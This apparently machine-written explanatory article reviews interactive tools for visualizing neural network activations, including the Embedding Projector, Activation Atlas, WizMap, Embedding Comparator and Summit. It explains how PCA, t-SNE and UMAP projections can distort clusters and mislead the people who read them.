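# Interactive visual analytics systems for exploring deep network representations

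## What these tools display and why they are needed

Interactive visual analytics systems for neural networks display a network's internal activity and let a person search, filter and select parts of it. A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces long lists of unlabelled numbers. The systems turn those numbers into scatterplots, graphs, ranked lists and highlighted texts, which a researcher can use to look for patterns and form hypotheses about how the network works. The broader field of visual analytics combines automatic computation with human perception and judgement to study datasets too large for a person to read.

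Well-known examples are the Embedding Projector, which shows vectors as a cloud of points, and Summit, which uses a graph to show what an image classifier has learned about a class. More recent systems let users browse the internal features of language models. All of these tools work from much the same kind of data.

### Activations, layers and channels

A network consists of units, each of which takes in numbers and outputs one number, called its *activation*. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. The activations of one layer for one input, written in a fixed order, form an *activation vector*, and a *representation* is the way the network encodes the input in those activations. Suppose a layer had only three units, and a photograph of a husky gave (0.2, 0.0, 3.1), one of a wolf (0.3, 0.0, 2.8) and one of a teapot (4.0, 1.7, 0.1). The husky and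 wolf vectors are close together and the teapot vector is far from both, which is the kind of arrangement users of these tools hope to see. An *embedding* is a vector that stands for an item such as a word, an image or a text; many embeddings are the activation vectors of one chosen layer.

Running many inputs through the network produces a table of vectors, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. For a language model the rows are tokens (words or pieces of words), because the model computes a separate vector for each one. These tables are large even for a small language model such as Gemma-2-2b, which Google released in 2024. It has 26 layers, and its residual stream, the pathway that carries information from layer to layer, holds 2,304 numbers per token. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser for this model that relies on a collection of 36,864 passages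 of 128 tokens. For that collection, each of the 26 layers has a table with 4.7 million rows and 2,304 columns, or about 10.9 billion numbers.

In a convolutional layer of an image network, a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the image or the previous layer's output and produces one number at each position. These numbers form a two-dimensional map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A filter and its map together are called a *channel*. A layer with 512 channels and 14-by-14 maps outputs 100,352 numbers per image. A tool can reduce each map to its highest or average value, which restores the simple table with one column per channel but discards the pattern's location in the image.

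### Projections: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

A *projection* is a two- or three-dimensional picture of high-dimensional vectors. Three methods are the usual choices, and they preserve different things.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. After subtracting the average vector, it finds the unit vector w₁ for which the values w₁·x have the largest variance, then a perpendicular unit vector w₂ with the largest remaining variance. It plots each x at (w₁·x, w₂·x). Repeated runs give the same picture, apart from mirror flips. Two groups that differ only along a direction PCA has dropped will overlap in the plot.

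t-SNE, which dates from 2008, keeps neighbours together at the expense of distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. The method first gives every pair of points an affinity, the chance that point i would pick point j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with the sum over all k other than i

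t-SNE tunes the width σᵢ of the Gaussian around each point separately, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The method then averages the affinities in the two directions of each pair to get p. It computes similar affinities q from the screen positions, using 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) in place of the exponential, and moves the screen points step by step to reduce the mismatch Σ p log(p/q). This measure penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing distant points close together. The result is typically a set of tight clusters, and the distances between them mean little.

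*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) introduced a method that also starts from neighbours. For each point, it finds the k nearest others, where k is a setting, and gives each link a strength exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance to that neighbour, ρ is the distance to the nearest one and σ is a local scale. The link to the nearest neighbour therefore always has strength 1, in both crowded and sparse regions. A link's strength can differ depending on which of its two points it is computed from, so UMAP combines the two values a and b into a + b − ab, which produces one weighted graph. It then arranges the points on the screen so that a graph computed from their screen positions matches the original as closely as possible.

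*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier benchmarks and user studies that t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA is better for judging how far apart or how dense the clusters are. Yet of 136 visual analytics papers it reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for questions about distance, and more than 40 percent gave no reason for their choice of method. Even the advice on outliers is questionable, because Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point substantially farther out than all the rest, and they observed distant outliers disappearing into clusters. To find unusual inputs, it is safer to check distances in the original data.

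### Features, and what a tool can show about one

The columns of an activation table would be the natural place to start reading if each unit stood for one thing. Usually it does not: individual units in language models tend to activate for several unrelated concepts, as Li and colleagues point out. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2b. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

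f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x has 2,304 entries and f, in the smallest version, has 16,384. Training sets the weight matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ (unrelated to the widths above) sets an entry of f to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, called a *feature*, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term measures the error of the rebuilt vector and the second penalises the number of active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

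Concepts do not appear in that formula. Many features match a recognisable concept, but the match needs to be checked. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from any concepts the language model itself may use.

The SAE also makes the list longer. With 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, Gemma-2-2b has 425,984 features in its residual stream alone. At a minute each, reading them would take about 7,100 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. (The minute is a round figure, and the time experts spend on a feature varies.) The whole Gemma Scope suite, which covers larger models and other sites within each layer, has more than 30 million features. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is larger still. It supplies sets of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer of Gemma 3 models with up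 to 27 billion parameters, and reading one of the larger sets at the same rate would take over 4,000 hours. No one will read all these features in order, so the tools exist to help people choose which ones to look at.

Once a user has picked a unit or feature, most tools offer its *top-activating examples*, the inputs from a dataset on which it is most active. For a language model, these are passages with the most strongly activating tokens highlighted. The examples are real data and easy to collect, but they cover only the top of the activation range. A feature that peaks on Bible verses might also respond, more weakly, to any archaic English, so it is useful to look at passages from lower activation levels as well.

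An *automatic explanation* is a short description of a feature that a language model writes from the feature's top-activating examples. Li and colleagues use explanations generated by GPT-4o-mini. These make hundreds of thousands of features searchable by keyword, which is a large practical gain, but they inherit any bias in the examples. Li and colleagues regard them as quick but not robust.

*Feature visualization* is used mainly for image networks. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise that activation, and repeats. The resulting synthetic image shows a pattern that strongly activates the unit, even if no photograph in the dataset contains it. However, the image may not resemble any input the network will receive in use.

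*Steering*, unlike the other techniques, changes the model's computation. The user raises or lowers a feature's activation while the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector. The user then compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

### Overview, filter, details

Most of these interfaces follow a rule from Shneiderman's (1996) *The Eyes Have It*: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had rediscovered the rule in ten projects. The overview shows the whole collection, in these tools often as a projection with one point per input or feature. Users then filter out what they don't care about, ideally with the display updating in under a tenth of a second. When a few dozen items remain, they can click on one to see its details. Shneiderman also asked for a history of the user's actions and complained that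 most prototypes kept none. A history is still useful when someone finds a striking pattern and then has to explain how to get back to it.

In an interface with *linked views*, selecting items in one panel highlights the same items in the others. A user can draw a loop around a group of points in a projection and read the corresponding texts in the panel alongside. ConceptViz, by Li and colleagues, has six linked views. The user types a concept, sees which layers' SAEs match it best, looks over a map of features, and opens one to read its passages and explanation. Two more views let users check their interpretation by running their own sentences through the model and by steering. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a simpler page for *Gemma-3-27B*, where users can search explanations, hover over a feature to preview it, and click to lock it for closer study.

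### Findings, insights and four claims

*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes findings from insights. A *finding* is an interesting observation that an analyst makes with the system, such as a pattern or the unexpected absence of one. An *insight* is what the analyst concludes by interpreting the finding in terms of the subject under study, which for these tools is the network. The paper uses the example of a cluster on a screen. In a network tool, an analyst might see that forty points form a clump and conclude that the layer represents legal language separately from other formal prose. Because such a conclusion could be wrong, Sacha and colleagues advise treating an insight as a hypothesis until someone has validated it.

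The word "insight" is also used more loosely. Battle and Ottley (2023), in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers and found insights defined as remarks users make, statistical facts about the data, hypotheses, and links between what users see and what they already know. The definition matters for evaluation because a study that counts remarks can report many insights without checking whether any of them are true of the network.

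A user who spots the clump of legal texts might go on to claim any of the following:

1. The display shows a pattern. Points for legal texts sit together on the screen.
2. The activations contain the pattern. In all 2,304 dimensions, the vectors for legal texts lie closer to one another than to the rest.
3. The pattern affects the model's output. Changing the activations that set legal texts apart changes what the model writes.
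4. Acting on the pattern improves something. A developer who uses it to adjust the model gets, for example, fewer legal errors.

A user can see a pattern in the display without knowing whether the activations contain it. For t-SNE, Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has an impostor, a dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but with clusters as weakly separated as one likes. This works because a constant added to every squared distance cancels between numerator and denominator in the affinity formula above. A large enough constant therefore makes all points almost equally far apart without changing the map. The researchers built such an impostor for measurements of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were nearly indistinguishable. The order of nearest neighbours was the same in both datasets, so the map was not wrong about which points were near each other, but it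 carried no information about how strong the clusters were.

Projections can also misrepresent which points are neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for almost all possible neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the number of points, but a screen can show only two or three. Neighbour graphs of activations are not random, and some may be easier to draw, but the growth typically persists even for graphs with marked clusters. Rerunning the projection to see whether a cluster reappears is not a sufficient check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports datasets whose clusters change from run to run, and others whose projections are extremely stable while fitting noise. It is better to measure distances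 between the original vectors.

Later layers may not use a pattern even if it is present, which is why Li and colleagues include steering in their system. Lieberum and colleagues also separate these two questions when they evaluate an SAE. They measure the share of variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructed vector replaces the original. The unexplained share was roughly comparable across sites within a layer, but the damage to prediction was consistently greater in the residual stream.

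The most ambitious claim is that acting on a pattern improves something, and it often goes untested. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning. Most aimed at concrete improvements to a model or its development, but the papers usually did not evaluate those improvements directly.

The evidence on these tools comes from their authors' demonstrations, user ratings and comments, sessions with experts, experiments where the right answer is known in advance, and reviews of the published evaluations.

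## Interactive maps of embeddings and activations

An interactive map lets the user zoom into a projection, search it, and click on a point to see the item it represents. The map needs only a table of vectors and a column of labels, so the same program works for an image classifier, a language model or a recommendation system.

### The Embedding Projector

In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) describe a web application that also comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Before settling on a design, they informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and looked at how people used the company's existing tools. Many people wanted to see an item's nearest neighbours, partly to decide whether to trust the embedding. For example, an engineer who has built an embedding of songs would hope to find "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven",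 and would worry if "Let It Go" were there. Several people wanted to see the overall shape of the data and pick out large clusters. Users were also interested in meaningful directions, like the one from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman".

The paper does not report the number of interviewees, all of whom worked for one company. But Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) later interviewed 13 embedding users from universities and industry for *Embedding Comparator* and found the first two habits again. Eleven compared the neighbourhoods of chosen items, and nine relied on projections.

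The Embedding Projector offers three projections, each in two or three dimensions. For PCA, it computes the ten directions of greatest variance, and the user picks two or three to plot. It also runs t-SNE in the user's browser. The third, a custom projection, lets the user explore meaningful directions. The user types two searches, and the program finds the points whose labels match each one. It then averages each group to get its centroid and uses the difference between the centroids as an axis.

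Suppose that, in a space of only two dimensions, the centroids are a = (2, 1) and b = (4, 5). The axis is then b − a = (2, 4). A point x lies at this fraction of the way from a to b:

t = (x − a)·(b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

For x = (3, 2), the difference x − a is (1, 1), the numerator is 1×2 + 1×4 = 6, and the denominator is 4 + 16 = 20, so the point falls 30 percent of the way along the axis. The point (1, 3) also gives 6/20, even though the distance between the two points is half the distance between the centroids. Items at the same position on a custom axis may therefore be very different in other ways.

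Smilkov and colleagues applied the custom axis to a collection of common email phrases and found what they call a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks. Such findings need care because the axis will separate almost any two groups used to define it. Take two groups of 20 vectors, each with 768 entries drawn at random from the same normal distribution. By chance alone, their centroids lie about √(2 × 768/20) ≈ 8.8 standard deviations apart, so the groups form two separate clusters along the axis. The entries of real embeddings are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. A simple safeguard is to build the axis from half of each group and check whether the remaining halves also separate along it.

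Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The program computes these in the original space, so errors in the projection do not affect them. The user can also select some points, such as a cluster or the results of a search, press "Isolate Points", and run PCA or t-SNE on that subset alone. This helps because a cluster may vary little along the directions in which the whole dataset varies most.

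Users also wanted to share what they had found, so the program can save a view as a small file, called a bookmark, and colleagues can step through a series of them. The file includes the t-SNE coordinates, which matters because a new run could arrange the same points differently. It does not record the searches and discarded views that came before the saved one.

### Activation Atlas

A map of labelled points shows which inputs a network represents similarly, but the user has to guess what those inputs have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the points with pictures of what the network responds to. They worked with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and built each atlas as follows:

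1. They fed one million images from the training set through the network. For each image they kept the activation vector at one random position in a chosen layer. The vector has one entry per channel, 512 in some layers.
2. UMAP arranged the million vectors in two dimensions.
3. They laid a grid over this arrangement and averaged all the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they optimised a synthetic image until its activations pointed in nearly the same direction. This is feature visualization applied to a whole vector instead of a single unit.
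5. They labelled each cell with the class it most supports.

To label a cell, they computed h · ∇ₕ(score) for each activation vector h in the cell and each class, then averaged the results for each class over the cell. The gradient ∇ₕ(score) is the rate at which the class's score rises with each entry of h, so the product estimates how much the vector adds to the score. In early layers these estimates are small and the labels fairly arbitrary.

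The atlas of a middle layer has regions of animal heads, fur, legs, bodies of water, fruit, text and people. Users can dim everything that does not support a chosen class. When the class is "fireboat", a middle layer shows windows, cranes and water, which fireboat photographs tend to contain.

Averaging can produce misleading pictures. If UMAP puts unlike vectors from two images in the same cell, say (5, 0) and (0, 5), their average is (2.5, 2.5), which neither image produced. The cell's picture may then show a blend that no real input evokes. Carter and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen grid can hide important features and that the result is sensitive to UMAP's settings. They also tried clustering methods such as k-means, which group the vectors by their original distances. They kept the grid because it made zooming possible and because the cluster pictures looked "subjectively worse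 and less interpretable". That is a reasonable choice for a browsing tool, but the grid's pictures may not be more accurate just because they are easier to interpret.

The same work includes an experiment that tests an interpretation of one view. In a view comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top prediction changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

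They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. About two in five images switched to the intended class, or about one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did more than cover the original object.

Carter and colleagues derived predictions from their atlas and many came true, which is good evidence that some of the patterns affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence for the atlas itself. They tested a single network, and they note that many class comparisons reveal no such patches. They also did not test patches that people guessed without an atlas, so the success rate does not measure how much the atlas helped. As attacks, the patches were much less reliable than patches optimised directly by computer. The researchers also consider atlases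 inadequate for improving a model step by step, partly because atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare.

### Maps of millions of points

When a map shows millions of points, users can't learn what a region contains by clicking on each point. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) adds labels that change as the user zooms, like place names on an online map. It starts from a finished projection, such as one made with UMAP, and divides it into four equal squares, then repeatedly divides each square into four to build a tree of nested squares.

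For text data, the program treats all the documents in a square as one long document and labels the square with words that are frequent there and rare in other squares. It starts with the smallest squares and merges their word counts to label the larger ones. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop. For images and other data, the program shows the items closest to the average of the square.

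The map also has contour lines showing where points are dense. WizMap draws them by putting a small Gaussian hill on every point, adding up the hills on a 200-by-200 grid, and connecting places of equal height. A user might start with contours and broad labels, zoom in on a dense area, and switch on the individual points only there. Wang and colleagues chose this combination partly because an earlier user study had found that contours alone made it hard to explore local detail.

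The paper demonstrates WizMap with two invented analysts working on real data. One studies 1.8 million prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 1.8 million of its images, all turned into vectors by a model called CLIP. He notices that prompts about art lie far from prompts about photography, and that the region labelled "movie" is less dense for images than for prompts. He also finds a dense cluster of art portraits among the images, and suspects that Stable Diffusion has trouble with photorealistic faces. Wang and colleagues do not test that suspicion. It relies on the density of points in a UMAP projection, and UMAP preserves density poorly, so the example also shows how easily a smooth display can lead to a doubtful conclusion.

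Apple's Embedding Atlas (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make embedding maps quicker to set up. It can compute the vectors, run UMAP and label clusters within the browser. It also links the map to charts and a table of other information about each item. In the paper's example, a user exploring 196,630 wine reviews restricts the country chart to the United States, France and Italy, and the map highlights the 140,732 matching reviews.

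Their two-part evaluation begins with a speed test on synthetic points, run on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip and 32 gigabytes of memory. The program drew up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. Even the lower rate redraws the map every 40 milliseconds, well within Shneiderman's limit of a tenth of a second. However, the test view had only 2.56 million pixels (1,600 by 1,600), so 4 million points cannot each have their own pixel. At that scale the user sees density whether or not the program draws contours.

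The second part compares Embedding Atlas with five other tools, including the Embedding Projector and WizMap, on eight features such as linked charts, search and data import. Two of Embedding Atlas's authors did the scoring, and they gave another tool only partial credit if it offered a subset of what Embedding Atlas can do. The comparison is useful for seeing which functions exist, but scoring done this way could hardly have ranked another tool first.

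Neither part measures whether people learn anything true from the map. The speed test measures how long it takes to draw points that already have positions, which excludes computing vectors and running UMAP. It also doesn't measure whether the projection has separated true neighbours or whether a cluster label misdescribes its contents. A fast map lets users look at more views in an hour, which could lead to more discoveries or more false patterns. Ren et al. and Wang et al. both leave user studies to future work.

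### Comparing two embeddings

Smilkov and colleagues listed the comparison of two embeddings as future work. A developer might want to know how extra training changed a model, but two separate maps don't show this reliably because their axes need not correspond. Boggust and colleagues found that their interviewees often chose a few words to look up by hand. Several worried that they would miss surprises this way or seem to be cherry-picking.

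Their Embedding Comparator avoids aligning the two spaces. For each item w, it finds the k nearest neighbours in the first space, N₁(w), and in the second, N₂(w), and measures their overlap:

similarity(w) = |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)| / |N₁(w) ∪ N₂(w)|

The score is 0 when the two lists share no items and 1 when they are identical. With the default k of 50, two lists that share 25 items contain 75 different items, so the score is 25/75, or one third. The formula uses only the identities of the neighbours, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

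The program computes this score for every item and lists the items in two columns, one starting with the least similar and the other with the most similar. Each item has a panel, called a domino, with two small plots of its neighbours and lists of the neighbours that are shared or unique to one model. A histogram of all the scores and a PCA projection of each space appear beside the panels. The user can filter the panels by dragging across the histogram or drawing a loop in a projection.

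In one demonstration, a researcher compared word embeddings before and after training on the sentiment of film reviews. The neighbours of "bore" shifted from words like "carrying" to words like "boring", and the number 7 moved closer to positive adjectives, presumably because reviewers give scores out of ten. "Generous" unexpectedly became more negative, so the researcher checked the reviews and found phrases such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". This check makes the example convincing because it explains the change with evidence from outside the display.

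Ranking every item removes much of the arbitrariness of choosing words by hand, but it doesn't establish how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting weights can give a word different neighbours, and a rare word may shift more than a common one. Comparing two such runs first would give a baseline. The results also depend on k, the number of neighbours compared. In embeddings of English books from different decades, "les" keeps the same few French neighbours, so its similarity score is high at small k but can fall as k increases. Boggust and colleagues also had 15 participants compare the tool with their usual notebook software.

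### How projections distort

The main objection to all these maps is that they may show something the vectors do not contain. In *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) use maps of the Earth to explain the two basic errors. Flattening the globe from front to back puts Washington next to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, which makes them *false neighbours*. A Mercator map puts Alaska and Russia at opposite edges although they almost touch, which is a *tear*. False neighbours can merge two clusters into one, and a tear can split one cluster into two.

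Small differences in the data can also produce large differences in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by no more than 1 percent, and got strikingly different plots depending on the changes. They prove that t-SNE can produce any of its possible plots from data arbitrarily close to this structureless arrangement. High-dimensional data are often close to it, because distances between points tend to become similar as the number of dimensions grows.

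Adding a single point can cause the opposite failure, in which real clusters vanish. Bergam and colleagues generated two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE displayed correctly. When they added one point at the mean of the dataset, the clusters disappeared from the plot. In many dimensions, points scattered around a centre are farther from each other than from the centre, so a point placed there can become the nearest neighbour of almost all the others. These cases are constructed, but the researchers also observed the effect in real high-dimensional datasets.

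A projection can also misplace items that belong between two groups. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) reviewed projection methods in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* and tried six of them on four datasets. They note that in t-SNE and UMAP maps of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one ancestral group instead of between the two. A text that mixes two topics could be misplaced in the same way.

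One way to measure such errors is to count how many neighbours survive the projection. Let N(i) be the k nearest neighbours of point i in the original space and M(i) its k nearest neighbours on the screen, for n points in all. The share preserved is

Q = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)|

Q is 0.4 if, on average, four of each point's ten original nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest on the screen. Placing the points at random would give a Q of about k/(n − 1), or 0.00002 for ten neighbours (k) and half a million points (n). A map of that many points with Q = 0.1 is thousands of times better than chance, but on average nine of the ten points shown nearest to an item are not among its original ten neighbours. As de Bodt and colleagues say of quality measures in general, the best achievable score is usually unknown, so it is often unclear whether a map is good enough.

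With k = 10, t-SNE preserved neighbours best on all four datasets. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that tries to reproduce all pairwise distances, did best on a second measure, the correlation between original and on-screen distances. This agrees with the usual advice to read neighbours from t-SNE and distances from PCA, but PCA shows little recognisable structure for embeddings like those in one of the datasets. That dataset consists of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each encoded by a language model as 768 numbers. The first two PCA directions accounted for only 6.6 percent of the variance, and the PCA picture was a fuzzy cloud, while UMAP and t-SNE produced clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

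De Bodt and colleagues also advise against running further analysis on two-dimensional positions, since any distortions carry over into the results. Several of the tools do this. WizMap builds its labels from squares on the screen, Embedding Atlas finds clusters by on-screen density, and Activation Atlas averages vectors by grid cell. The labels help users navigate the map, but they are not independent evidence that a cluster exists, because they come from the same positions that made the points look like a cluster. Browsers for language-model features often include similar maps, with one point per feature, and the same caution applies.

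### How people read projections

Distortion matters only if it leads people to wrong conclusions, and there is fairly little evidence on whether it does. De Bodt and colleagues found that user studies of projections are relatively rare. The existing studies suggest that people often treat the methods as black boxes and prefer eye-catching pictures, which favours clear separation between groups. In one study, however, novices preferred gradual patterns to distinct clusters, while experts' preferences depended on the dataset.

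The Embedding Projector has an elaborate 3D view that enlarges nearer points, fades distant ones and starts with a slow rotation. In *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013) compared interactive 3D plots with flat plots and grids of many small plots. Two people inspected 816 scatterplots from 75 datasets and scored how well each coloured class stood apart. Flat plots worked best for separating clusters, according to the summary in *Clustrophile* (2017), a paper on a clustering tool. With only two people scoring, the study is more a survey of plots than an experiment on users. Because the classes were already coloured, it also provides little evidence about discovering unknown groups.

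In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of method affects readers. According to Jeon and colleagues, participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP but compared distances between clusters more accurately with methods like PCA. So the strengths and weaknesses shown by computed measures also affect what people conclude.

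In their review, Jeon and colleagues found that misuse persisted after influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019, respectively. They interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them, and concluded that the main cause was limited knowledge combined with little incentive to learn more. Several users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism" because reviewers rarely question them. About half the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable for the task.

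Jeon and colleagues count a paper as misusing a method when the method does not suit the task. They did not check whether the resulting conclusions were false, and they could not account for settings because almost none of the papers reported them. Their figures also come from visual analytics, where t-SNE and UMAP are especially popular. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) looked at biology, chemistry, physics and business and found PCA much more common there. Researchers in those fields used projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

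### Checking a map against the original vectors

Heulot and colleagues tested one remedy in a controlled experiment. Their display, ProxiViz, colours each point on the map by its distance, in the original data, from the point under the mouse. False neighbours appear darker than true ones, and true neighbours that the projection has torn away appear light. Twenty-four data analysts answered questions about eight datasets with known clusters, such as handwritten digits and spoken letters, first with a plain projection and then with ProxiViz. The experiment had 1,536 trials.

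ProxiViz improved analysts' accuracy by 16 percentage points when they judged whether a marked point was an outlier. When they judged whether two marked groups belonged to the same cluster, accuracy rose by 35 points overall and by 74 on the difficult cases. With the plain projection, analysts therefore got at most 26 percent of those difficult yes-or-no questions right. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the projection was misleading them.

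The researchers picked the difficult questions because they involved distortions or poorly separated clusters, so the figure does not measure how often maps mislead in ordinary use. The analysts also always saw the plain version first, so practice may have given ProxiViz some advantage. The projections came from MDS and a related method, on datasets of at most 365 items. ProxiViz took about twice as long as the plain version on the difficult questions. When analysts had to count all the clusters, which meant moving the mouse from place to place and remembering what they had seen, ProxiViz took three times as long and brought no significant gain. Analysts' confidence did not differ significantly between the two displays and had little relation to whether their answers were right.

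Neighbour lists like those in the Embedding Projector apply the same idea without colour. They avoid false neighbours and tears, but they depend on how the program measures distance. For the vector (1, 1), straight-line distance makes (1, 0) a closer neighbour than (5, 5), while cosine distance, which compares only directions, puts (5, 5) at distance zero. A list also always has k entries, even for an item that resembles nothing else in the data.

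Ranked lists can also be identical for a strongly clustered dataset and for a weakly clustered impostor of the kind that Bergam and colleagues built. A user can tell the two apart by comparing an item's distances to its nearest neighbours with its distances to unrelated items. Suppose an item's nearest neighbour is at a squared distance of 1 and a typical unrelated item is at 9, so that the unrelated item is three times as far away. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, but the two items are now 31.64 and 31.76 away, a difference of 0.4 percent. The Embedding Projector prints distances only for the nearest neighbours, so a user would also need the distances to some randomly chosen items.

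Other remedies address the projection itself. Jeon and colleagues point to newer methods such as densMAP and UMATO, which preserve distances and density better than t-SNE and UMAP. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) extends a finished map from its own points to every possible input, to study where misleading patterns come from. De Bodt and colleagues recommend looking at several methods and settings and, when an argument relies heavily on a map, reporting the share of neighbours it preserves.

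Above all, they advise testing any hypothesis from a map by other means. In their own research, for example, a map of research abstracts revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Readers can check this finding against retraction records, which exist independently of the map.

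## Summit and the summary of whole classes as graphs

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that tries to show both which inputs an image classifier represents alike and how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. A map of one layer shows only the first. For each class, Summit draws a *class attribution graph*. Its nodes are the channels that respond most strongly to images of the class, and its links run from channels in one layer to the channels they feed in the next.

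Hohman and colleagues designed Summit to summarize whole classes because explanations of single predictions are tedious to compare. To learn which features a network uses to recognize wolves, a user would otherwise have to read explanations for many wolf photographs and work out what they have in common. The researchers tried Summit on InceptionV1 and the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes.

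### How Summit builds the graph

Summit covers nine layers of InceptionV1, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. It finds the channels that matter for a class in three steps:

1. It runs every image through the network and reduces each channel's map to its highest value. An average would dilute a strong response in one small part of the image.
2. For each image, it divides the maxima in a layer by their sum, which gives every channel a share of the total. It keeps the channels with the largest shares, as long as these add up to no more than 3 percent.
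3. For each class, it counts the images for which it kept a given channel.

Suppose a layer has five channels with maxima of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, which add up to 100, so each number is also a percentage share. At a threshold of 70 percent, Summit keeps the first two channels, because 40 + 30 = 70. It would keep one channel at 69 percent and three at 85 percent. The real threshold is only 3 percent because real layers have hundreds of channels. If 512 channels had equal maxima, each would hold about 0.2 percent of the total, and Summit would keep 15 of them.

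Keeping a fixed number of channels per image would be simpler, but it would include weak channels when one dominates and omit strong ones when many are about equally active. When the strongest channel alone holds more than 3 percent, the formula for the percentage rule, taken literally, keeps nothing, but the description in words implies that Summit would keep that channel.

The links come from the arithmetic of convolution. Channel j in one layer adds up contributions from all the channels i in the layer before:

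Yⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢ is the map of channel i, Kᵢⱼ is the part of channel j's filter that applies to that map, and ∗ stands for convolution. Each term in the sum is a two-dimensional map, and Summit takes its highest value as the influence of i on j. For every image and every channel j, Summit records the five earlier channels with the greatest influence, then counts how often each link was among the five across the class. Some of the parallel paths between InceptionV1's main layers have an intermediate step, and for these Summit uses the smaller of the two link weights.

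The result is a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links, far too many to draw. To choose among them, Summit uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Imagine a walker who moves from channel to channel, following heavily weighted links more often than light ones. Now and then the walker jumps to a new channel, and favours those with high image counts. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there, which satisfies

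r = d·Mr + (1 − d)·p

where r lists the scores, M holds the link weights as probabilities, p holds the image counts as probabilities and d is the chance of following a link instead of jumping. A channel therefore scores well if it is often among the most active and also has strong links with other such channels. Summit first divides the counts in each layer by the layer's largest count, so that no layer dominates, and runs the algorithm for 100 rounds. It then draws the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5 percent of that layer's total score.

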